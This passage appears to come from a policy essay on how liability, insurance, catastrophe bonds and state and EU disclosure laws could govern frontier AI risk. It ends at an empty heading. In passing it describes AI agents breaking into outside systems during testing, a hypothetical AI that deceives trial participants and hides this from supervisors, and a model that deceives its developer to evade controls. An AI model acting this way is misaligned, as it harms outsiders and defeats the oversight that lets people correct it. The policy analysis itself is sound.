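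Letting officials lower the compute threshold would help only if they did so quickly. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and the requirement falls threefold each year. If the next review is two years away and any change requires six months' notice, the capability would take only about 6 × 10²⁴ operations by the time a lower threshold took effect, a sixteenth of the original figure. A legislature could let the agency review the threshold every six months and lower it as far as a minimum set in the statute, so that developers would know how low it could go. The legislature could also cover any company that meets either the compute test or the spending test. This would bring in Birch immediately, but not the small company with the adapted open-weight model, which meets neither.

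## Liability and insurance as ways to price harm

A legislature that doubts it can choose a developer's precautions can make the developer pay for the damage and let it choose them itself. The developer then weighs each safety measure against the damages that measure might avoid, and no official has to write a rule about testing or security. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), comments on a state report by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that liability grows automatically with the risk. In the precaution model, liability raises s, the developer's share of the harm.

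A Pigouvian tax would also raise s, but governments make little use of such taxes. Shavell observes in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that liability covers much of the field of accidents, from oil spills to car collisions. The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks liability also suits AI better than a tax would. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he argues that officials can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide but not the danger added by one decision in an AI laboratory. If an AI system injures someone, though, the harm will often be traceable to a particular system and developer.

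### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer owes damages only if it took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts usually apply negligence and keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that strict liability and negligence lead to the same precautions in the simplest case. Under strict liability, the developer pays for both its precautions and the whole expected harm, so it chooses the level of care that is best for everyone. Under negligence, the court sets that level as the standard, and the developer meets it exactly, since spending less would expose it to the full damages and spending more would gain it nothing. But negligence requires the court to work out the best level of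 care and find out what the developer did, whereas strict liability only requires it to measure the harm. If developers expect courts to make mistakes, they may also take excessive care to avoid being wrongly found negligent.

Negligence and strict liability differ more in how they affect the decision to do something risky at all. Suppose a new agent is worth $60 million, reasonable precautions cost $20 million, and the agent will still do $50 million of expected harm to outsiders. Under negligence, the developer pays only for the precautions, so it releases the agent and makes $40 million. Under strict liability, it would lose $10 million, so it would hold the agent back until it found a safer design. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares this with a driver who runs somebody over in a large SUV. The court considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth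 the risk or the car needed to be so big.

Weil therefore wants courts to treat training and releasing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like keeping a tiger. He adds that negligence liability only pushes developers to adopt well-established precautions, while strict liability also rewards them for discovering new ones. This matters because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe.

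Strict liability is also somewhat more predictable than negligence. A developer knows that it will pay for harm, though not how much harm there will be, and does not have to guess what a jury will consider reasonable several years later. Neither rule gives officials the power to stop a model.

### Shavell's four conditions

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that decide whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

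Developers know far more than officials about their own models, which favours liability. But van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn that liability may discourage a developer from investigating or documenting a danger, because a plaintiff could later use the records to prove negligence. They also describe a kind of winner's curse. If several companies make honest errors in estimating the same risk, the one with the lowest estimate will be the keenest to go ahead and the least restrained by the threat of damages.

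Shavell cites estimates that lawyers' fees and other costs of lawsuits come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But these costs arise only after somebody suffers harm, while a regulatory agency needs a budget every year. This gives liability a considerable advantage for most activities but a small one for frontier AI, since an agency would have only five or ten companies to watch and a single accident could cost more than decades of inspections.

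The conditions on ability to pay and escape from suit both favour regulation, and they become more important as the possible harm grows.

### Harm larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages it would owe. In an example Ball gives in Hyperdimensional, a criminal uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, and Anthropic is worth $800 billion. Even if the victims took the whole company, they would recover only 16% of their losses. They would probably get less, because much of a developer's value comes from expected profits that such an attack might destroy.

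In the precaution model, a developer that bears 16% of the loss leaves 6.25 times the ideal risk. With the model's invented figures, it would spend $2.08 billion on safety instead of $3.91 billion. It would also have no financial reason to reduce damage above $800 billion. For example, a safeguard that cut the loss from $5 trillion to $1 trillion would not lower the damages it had to pay.

Stricter liability does not solve this problem, and can make it worse. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so it may take full care even if it could pay only part of the harm. In the precaution model, full care costs k·ln(p₀H/k). If the developer bears a share s of the harm, taking less care costs it at least k·ln(p₀sH/k) + k in safety spending and expected damages. Full care is therefore cheaper when ln(1/s) is below 1, or when the developer bears more than about 37%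 of the harm. Under strict liability, a developer with a 37% share would leave 2.7 times the ideal risk. Negligence has this advantage only if courts can tell what full care is, and a developer with a 16% share would take too little care under either rule, leaving the same risk.

### Harm that never reaches a court

Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a criminal who uses AI to steal somebody's bank password. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company made the model. Services Australia likewise did not know about the Medicare breach until OpenAI reported it.

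When injurers sometimes escape liability, courts can correct for this by awarding more than the loss. If an injurer has a probability q of having to pay for harm h, damages of h/q give it the right incentive. Suppose victims trace only one AI theft in four. A victim who lost $10,000 should then receive $40,000, which makes up for the three thefts that cost the developer nothing. But higher damages are no use if the loss exceeds what the company can pay. They also don't help much if the loss is so small that nobody can afford to sue over it, even though a cheap precaution would have prevented it.

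Delay weakens the incentive further. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that several years, or even decades, can pass between a claim and a final judgment. A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year would treat a $1 billion payment due in 15 years as costing about $240 million today, unless the court added interest. Most claims also settle before judgment, so other developers learn little from them about what reasonable care requires.

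Courts cannot deal with the worst cases. Weil points out that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a lesser catastrophe might still leave the legal system unable to function. Some smaller harms also fall outside tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. If AI helps someone interfere with an election, for example, no particular voter has a claim.

### Punitive damages for near misses

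Weil proposes that if an AI system does moderate harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court should make the developer pay punitive damages for that larger risk as well.

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, and ordinary damages are $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the 100 plaintiffs, so each receives another $20 million.

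The example leaves out the chance that a dangerous deployment causes no lawsuit. If only one in ten led to a lawsuit, a developer would expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages for a risk that costs society $2 billion. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to match that cost.

Near misses therefore have to be much more common than catastrophes, as Weil himself stresses. If there were 1,000 successful near-miss lawsuits for every catastrophe, each award would have to be $5 billion to cover the $5 trillion attack in Ball's example, which a large developer could pay. If there were only ten, each award would have to be $500 billion, more than half of what the company in his example is worth.

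The break-ins of mid-2026 suggest that near misses happen, but they also show that few might lead to an award of damages. Hugging Face did not sue, and two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the break-ins.

Current law is another obstacle. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they resist awards many times larger than the ordinary damages. In Weil's example the ratio is 200 to 1. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change these doctrines.

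A jury would also have to estimate the probability of something that did not happen. Reviewers of Carlsmith's work on AI catastrophe gave estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and expert witnesses might disagree as widely. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how a particular system failed. This is a good reply to someone who wants regulators to set precautions by estimating the risk, but it is less useful to a developer, which needs to know before release roughly what a jury will decide.

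### Making other developers share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making the rest of the industry pay any damages the responsible company cannot. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated by a formula from factors such as computing power and AI revenue. The scheme resembles the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails.

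Victims would recover more. If five developers were each worth $800 billion, together they could pay up to $4 trillion of a $5 trillion loss. For a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, one developer could in principle pay for all of it, and the others would owe nothing.

However, the company that causes the catastrophe still loses only its own $800 billion, so its direct incentive does not change. Any extra safety has to come from its rivals. Friedman expects the companies to watch one another, agree on common practices and share safety tools, perhaps with an exemption from antitrust law. Each would have good reason to monitor the others, but they all guard their methods closely. Under a formula based on computing power and revenue, a company that improved its security while staying the same size would also get no discount.

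Friedman hopes that shared liability will also slow the race between developers. Tan's racing model gives a reason to doubt this for the largest disasters, because liability slows the race in that model only because the first developer to deploy pays it alone. If a $5 trillion bill would ruin all five developers no matter who caused the disaster, it would not deter any of them from going first.

Spreading the cost might encourage a company to take risks at its rivals' expense. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own funds. He recognises that exhausting those funds could destroy a company close to a safety breakthrough. He therefore considers alternatives, such as a fixed trigger for the rivals' payments, which would be treated as loans.

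### Compulsory insurance

Insurance makes a developer pay for the risk of harm every year, even if no harm has occurred. Suppose the law requires $20 billion of cover and the insurer estimates a 0.5% chance of a full claim each year. Leaving out the insurer's own costs, the premium is $100 million a year. If better security halves the risk, the developer saves $50 million a year.

Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. If it cannot, better security will not lower the premium, and an insured company has less reason to be careful because the insurer will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard.

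*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews research on many industries to find out when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard. Insurers can do so only if companies were already too careless and if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard. Insurers have inspected companies, enforced safety codes and paid for research. But they have also underpriced policies to win customers, and helped policyholders avoid liability through superficial compliance or by hiding information.

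Trout thinks insurance has the most potential for rare, very large accidents that injure strangers. A company whose product often hurts its own customers will lose them, so the market already gives it some of the incentive to be careful that an insurer would. Strangers cannot take their business elsewhere, and managers easily persuade themselves that a rare disaster will not happen to them. One of Trout's examples, published about seven months before the Hugging Face breach, is a model that escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

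For this reason he would rather require a few major developers to carry substantial cover against catastrophes than impose a broad, shallow mandate that would divert insurers' effort to routine harms. He would like a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). It would face no price competition, and it could afford safety research because it would gain from every accident the research prevented. Car insurers have similarly funded an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. Trout would forbid pure captives, insurers that belong to the company they insure, because they leave the risk with that company.

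Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the study but whose business is close to what he recommends. His evidence from other industries is more independent. For example, research on environmental accidents found that companies with too few assets took too little care, and that compulsory insurance can help.

Unlike such companies, a frontier developer worth $800 billion could already pay a $20 billion claim, so a $20 billion policy does not increase what it stands to lose. Insurance would have to cover losses above $800 billion to correct the judgment-proof problem directly, and no insurer is likely to offer that. The benefit of insuring these developers would come mainly from an outsider's opinion of the risk and from shared research. But a small company that adapts an open-weight model to work on pathogens may have almost nothing to lose in court,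 and a large compulsory policy would make it pay for the danger or give up the project.

For insurance to price harm, the law also has to make developers liable for it. As LawAI points out, a company that never expects to pay for a harm has no reason to insure against it, and if the law requires it to buy a policy anyway, the premium will not reflect the risk.

Compulsory insurance can become a form of private approval. Weil would require coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and a developer that could neither buy it nor persuade investors to put up the money could not release the model. Insurers and investors would then decide which models are released, and they have an advantage over many officials because they lose money if they are too lenient. But a single insurer could block a model by quoting a price no developer could pay. A legislature that wants predictable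 law would have to require the insurer to publish its criteria and allow appeals.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers have no long record of AI losses to base prices on, and the losses from one disaster might exceed their capital. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising money to cover such losses from investors through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate fund, and the developer would pay them a high yearly return. If a predefined AI disaster occurred, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money.

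The essay assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of the fund each year and want four to six times that amount on top of it for taking an uncertain risk. The developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the fund annually. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. The essay suggests the market might reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion is a thousandth of the loss in Ball's example.

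To encourage safety, an independent index would rate each developer's precautions, and developers with better ratings would pay less. The savings would be small at first. A developer that halved its payment would save $5 million a year, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

The price of the bonds might be more useful than the money they raised, because officials and the public would learn from it what people with their own money at stake thought of a developer's safety. If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk was higher than the developer believed. The price would be a noisy signal, though, because an AI disaster would probably also bring down AI companies' shares, and investors would want extra compensation for the risk of losing money on both at once.

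Defining a disaster is also difficult. If the fund waits for a court to award damages, victims may wait for years. A measurable trigger, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, could speed up payment, but the fund might then pay out when little harm had occurred or fail to pay after a real catastrophe. AI Frontiers suggests setting the money aside when the measurable event happens and releasing it once a court confirms who is liable.

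### Tort law as the centre or a supplement

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should support regulation, and that a country forced to choose between them should probably choose regulation. Liability can fill the gap until a legislature acts. Afterwards it gives developers a second reason to obey safety rules, since courts treat a breach as strong evidence of negligence. They also see an advantage in having many courts decide, because companies may find them harder to influence than a single agency.

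In his reply, Weil relies mainly on liability and uses other measures to fill its gaps. He argues that regulators have to judge the risk earlier than a jury does and with less information. They can require well-known precautions, but a developer that expected to pay for harm would probably take those anyway. He accepts that courts develop law slowly, and wants legislatures to enact strict liability and punitive damages in advance. He proposes compulsory insurance to deal with overconfident companies.

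Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that strict liability would discourage innovation whose public benefits exceed its risks, because the developer would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit. Weil would address this by subsidising the benefits separately. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when innovation is worth more to society than to the innovator, a government may do better to set safety standards and reduce or remove liability for companies that meet them. Some American proposals would reduce or remove liability for certified developers.

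Weil rejects the compromise in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped nuclear power companies' liability for an accident and made them buy insurance up to the cap. He says a cap makes sense if the purpose is to compensate victims, but it removes the incentive to prevent the largest accidents. He thinks a country could accept that for nuclear power because engineers know how to make reactors safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would make AI safe.

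Weil's argument is persuasive for harm that a developer can pay for, such as the cleanup at Hugging Face. Liability puts the cost on the company that can best prevent the harm, and officials don't have to predict how a test environment will fail. For catastrophes, his argument depends on frequent near misses that victims notice and take to court. He concedes that without them, a country might need government approval of models as a backstop. He also admits that liability does little to fund safety research, whose benefits go largely to competitors, or to protect a laboratory from a foreign state's hackers. The case for regulation is therefore strongest for catastrophic risks, which are the main focus of frontier laws.

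### Current law and proposed changes

American developers already owe everyone a duty to take reasonable care. An injured person must also show that the harm was foreseeable, which is hard if a criminal misused the model or an agent did something nobody asked for. Van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that most courts did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one, so the stricter parts of product liability law might not apply. They also expected courts to be reluctant to call AI development abnormally dangerous.

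*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration embraced liability in October 2026 as a way to enforce AI safety. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but experts say American law may not cover rogue agents. It should at least become easier to prove that harm from such agents was foreseeable, since several developers' agents have now broken into outsiders' systems and OpenAI itself expects more such incidents.

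California's law AB 316 bars a company from defending itself against a claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, according to the website Humanoid Liability. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that it took ordinary care.

Members of Congress have proposed broader changes. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft that would oblige developers to prevent foreseeable harm. After the summer's break-ins, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents, with criminal as well as civil penalties, according to Graham's *AI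 firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) describes Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, comes closest to Weil's position. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. If several developers had contributed to the model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them, which would increase the money available to victims. A developer that released a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm done with adapted versions. If a small company adapted the model and caused such harm but couldn't pay for it, the original developer might have to.

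People are already suing under existing law. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls this one of the main routes to compensation in the near term. In November 2025, seven families sued AI developers, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide, according to AI Frontiers. Florida's attorney general has accused OpenAI of facilitating a mass shooting at Florida State University and wants a law that would impose heavy fines and payments to victims, as Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports. These disputes may settle what a plaintiff has to prove about a chatbot's part in a death. A large developer can almost certainly pay the damages, so these cases will not test what happens when a developer cannot.

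## Laws that require safety plans and incident reports

Someone who sues a developer has to find out what it tested and what its staff knew, but the developer holds most of the records. Disclosure laws require developers to record this information, publish some of it and report the rest to officials, whether or not anyone has been hurt. These duties are the core of every frontier-safety statute that an American state has enacted.

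California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that have trained a model above the compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each company must write, publish and follow a safety framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, lists ten matters the framework must cover. They include how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about a model that could, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages models it uses only internally.

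When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule it chooses. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Departing from its own plan counts as a violation, so the company has a legal duty to keep promises that outsiders would otherwise struggle to enforce.

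Safety plans and incident reports can change how a developer behaves even if the state never fines it. A developer whose plan names a danger will find it hard to tell a court later that the danger was unforeseeable. Rivals can see whether a competitor is holding back, and in Fudenberg and Koh's models restraint often depends on their being able to see this. Officials who hear of an incident early can warn others exposed to the same flaw. Customers and investors can also compare plans, though they have less reason to care about harm to strangers.

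These laws depend largely on someone noticing when a developer departs from its safety plan, and the developer's own employees are best placed to notice. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, but it protects only those responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

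### Three state laws on one template

New York's law was originally stricter. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed amendments with the legislature, and the amended act closely follows California's. The original let the attorney general seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The maximum penalties are now a tenth of those amounts.

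Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three acts as using the same core template. They share a compute threshold, a revenue threshold and a definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
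|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Ordinary incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, counted as in New York |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
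| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Main addition | None | The office can write rules and add reporting duties | A yearly audit by an independent third party |

New York also has a light form of registration. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current statement on file naming its owners and a contact for officials. The fine for not having one is $1,000 a day. Illinois asks for a similar statement, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make them easier to compare.

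The penalties cover fewer companies than the duties do. A smaller company that has trained a model above the compute threshold must also publish a basic report on each new model and report incidents. But the penalty clauses in California and New York name only large developers, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois penalties the same way. A smaller company that did not report an incident would break the law without facing those fines.

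The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines, though the deadlines have attracted the most comment. All three states recognise four kinds of incident. Three of these kinds require serious harm: somebody steals or tampers with a model and a person is hurt, a developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt, or a catastrophic risk materialises. In the fourth, a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

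OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, and the company told the Australian government on 10 September. A 15-day deadline counted from 12 August would have expired on 27 August, and a 72-hour deadline on 15 August. But neither deadline would have applied unless the agent's behaviour counted as deceiving OpenAI, since nobody was hurt and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. Even then, the report would have gone to an American state office, not the Australian government. The same gap in the definition of an incident helps explain why California did not consider the Hugging Face breach reportable. To learn from near misses, a legislature has to include them in its definition of an incident.

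### Where European law goes further

The three states require a developer to describe how it handles catastrophic risk and then to do what it described. The EU's AI Act directly requires a company whose model poses systemic risk to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and mitigate the risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A developer could comply with California's law by publishing an honest but ineffective plan and following it, which would not be enough to comply with the AI Act.

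A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the Act's requirements in more detail. Companies can choose to sign the Code and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that do not sign must show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. The state laws have no counterpart to the manipulation category. Signatories also give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, normally before release, and must in most cases use independent evaluators. A first incident report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen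 for other serious harm. A break-in by an AI agent could therefore be reportable even if it injured nobody.

The European rules require less public disclosure than the American ones. Signatories send most of this material to officials and have to publish summaries only where that helps to manage the risk, so a researcher or journalist may learn more from an American filing.

European officials also have far stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

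In the invented example used earlier for investment, each week of delay cost a developer $250 million. At that rate, California's maximum penalty equals the cost of about 40 minutes of delay. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, a 3% fine would be €900 million, or more than three weeks of delay. A developer that cared only about money might skip a two-day test and pay California's penalty, but it would hesitate if it expected the Commission to find out.

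### How specific the duties should be

The states and the EU have differed on whether to write detailed rules or broad standards, an old problem in drafting laws. Kaplow compared the two by weighing the cost of writing a law against the cost of applying it. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply a similar distinction to frontier AI. A principle might require frontier systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might name the exact test a model must undergo. Their analysis is much like Kaplow's, but they add that detailed rules encourage box-ticking.

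Schuett and colleagues propose starting mostly with principles and adding more rules as knowledge improves. In the meantime, they say, regulators and third parties should closely monitor how developers apply the principles, and governments should urgently build up their own expertise. They base the proposal on seven assumptions and accept that anyone who rejects those assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

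Most of the assumptions still hold. The risks are still changing and poorly understood, as the very wide spread in forecasts shows. Developers' incentives still differ from the public's. Developers are probably still best able to invent safety practices, even though two of them failed to contain their own hacking tests. Safety practices are more mature than they were in 2024. By September 2025 California's legislature described published frameworks as an industry best practice, so requiring every large developer to have one was no longer premature. There is much less agreement about what a good framework should contain.

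The assumption that officials lack expertise and information now holds for some governments more than others. The UK has its AI Security Institute, while California sends its incident reports to an office that mainly handles fires, floods and earthquakes.

I hesitate to assume that developers can cope with legal uncertainty, even though they can afford lawyers. The company in the investment example could afford lawyers too, and it still did better to wait until it knew how long the review would take. The assumption is safest for duties that do not delay a release.

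The remaining assumption is that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. This is plausible, since finding a flaw in one plan takes less foresight than writing a plan for every company. The states have relied on this assumption least. Their laws contain exact rules about dates and publication, but no principle that a model must be reasonably safe, and they assign no official to judge a plan's substance. The EU has come closer to the proposal, with a broad duty in the statute, a code that can change faster than the statute, and an office that oversees both.

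Legislatures can already set exact deadlines, report formats and a definition of an incident, because doing so requires no theory of AI safety. They cannot yet specify with the same confidence how dangerous a model must be before a company has to hold it back.

### What the laws have produced

SB 53 has produced public safety plans, and people outside government have checked developers against them. In May 2026 OpenAI published the plan the law requires, its Frontier Governance Framework. The company committed to assess each new model for the same four risks as the European Code and to assign it a tier from one to three for each risk. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, found no such tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

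OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and it describes the newer document as explaining how its existing practices meet legal requirements. But the Midas Project points out that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have assessed that risk under another heading, but if so, its published reports should let readers check.

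In February, a watchdog had already publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the same law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed that allegation as well. Fortune (2026) wrote that the case might become the law's first test.

These disputes are some evidence that publication works. A small non-profit compared a company's promise with its conduct at no cost to the state, which was possible only because both were public. The disputes also show how small the possible penalties are, although the statute does not specify how to count violations. If each of the three releases was one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. If each missing tier was a violation, there would be twelve and the maximum would be $12 million.

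Incident reports are harder to assess because the law exempts them from public-records requests. California's emergency office must produce an anonymised summary every year, but only from 1 January 2027. New York's requirement begins a year later, and the first Illinois summary is due by January 2029.

California's largest action so far is a response to the Hugging Face breach. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in November, and CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he also accuses it of stonewalling the state's investigations.

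The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance in its caption, but one of its central allegations is about disclosure. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight when it did not. If a court agrees, a developer's public statements about safety will carry legal risk well beyond SB 53's $1 million penalty. That would encourage honesty, but it might also encourage developers to publish no more than they have to.

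The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents' break-ins, perhaps before the end of December, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters on 4 December. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. It added that some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research.

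Those lawyers can point to Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development on a model from the Act before the model reaches the market. The Commission can reply that Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use, and that this duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The Article 2 exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test that reached a stranger's production database seems to fit that description, even if nobody intended it to.

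The exemption may cover some models and not others. OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype that took part in the Hugging Face breach, so the case for exempting it is strongest. But OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, before the breach, and if Europeans could use it, the exemption is harder to claim for that model. If the exemption covers all of this testing, European law, like California's incident rule, will not have applied to the summer's most instructive accidents.

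### One national rule or several

Congress could replace the state laws by preempting them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and verification, or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targeted. States would have kept their general laws, rules on how people use AI, protections for children, and control over what AI their own agencies buy.

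The clause was narrower than earlier attempts to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on those laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A June 2026 discussion draft from the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked, for three years, any state law that specifically regulated the development of AI models. The clause in the July 2026 bill covered less but had no expiry date. The sponsors have since revised the bill so that it would leave stronger state laws in place.

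Supporters of a single national rule have a good point that one state's legislators can end up deciding for the whole country. A developer sells the same model in every state, so in practice it has to meet the strictest state's requirements everywhere. If those requirements delay a useful model, most of the people who have to wait for it live in other states and cannot vote out the legislators responsible. Federal officials also know things about foreign threats that state officials do not.

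The complaint about a confusing patchwork is weaker for now. A developer can satisfy all three states by writing a detailed plan, reporting incidents within 72 hours and hiring an auditor. California and New York can also accept a federal incident report in place of their own if the federal standard is at least as strict, and Illinois has a similar arrangement. But the patchwork could get worse, because New York's office can add reporting duties and dozens of other states could pass their own laws.

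The argument for state laws starts from the absence of a federal one. Governor JB Pritzker, signing the Illinois act, said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but were unwilling, according to Capitol News Illinois. In November 2025, Bonta joined a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general against another preemption proposal, arguing in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) that states must be free to develop new approaches. (California is less keen on local experiments: SB 53 itself preempts any city or county rule on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.)

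Congress will learn less from state experiments than this argument suggests. Rogers's study of medical devices relied on a comparison group, but a frontier developer that changes its practices for California changes them for everyone, so no unaffected state is left for comparison. The three state laws also follow one template, so they offer little variety. States can still discover whether a duty is workable. Illinois, for example, will find out whether there are enough competent auditors before Congress has to decide whether to require audits nationwide.

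Whether preemption makes people safer depends mostly on what replaces the state laws. The July bill would have raised the penalty to $1 million per violation per day and required developers to report losing control of a model even if no one was injured. Supporters of SB 53 would have gained on both points. But the bill did not tie the federal duties to the ban on state ones, so a court might have struck down the duties and left the ban in place. Setting a federal minimum and letting states add to it would avoid that risk but give up uniformity. Uniformity is most valuable for incident reports, because a single form and deadline would save time in an emergency, and least valuable for duties that nobody has tried yet.

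### A poor plan, faithfully followed

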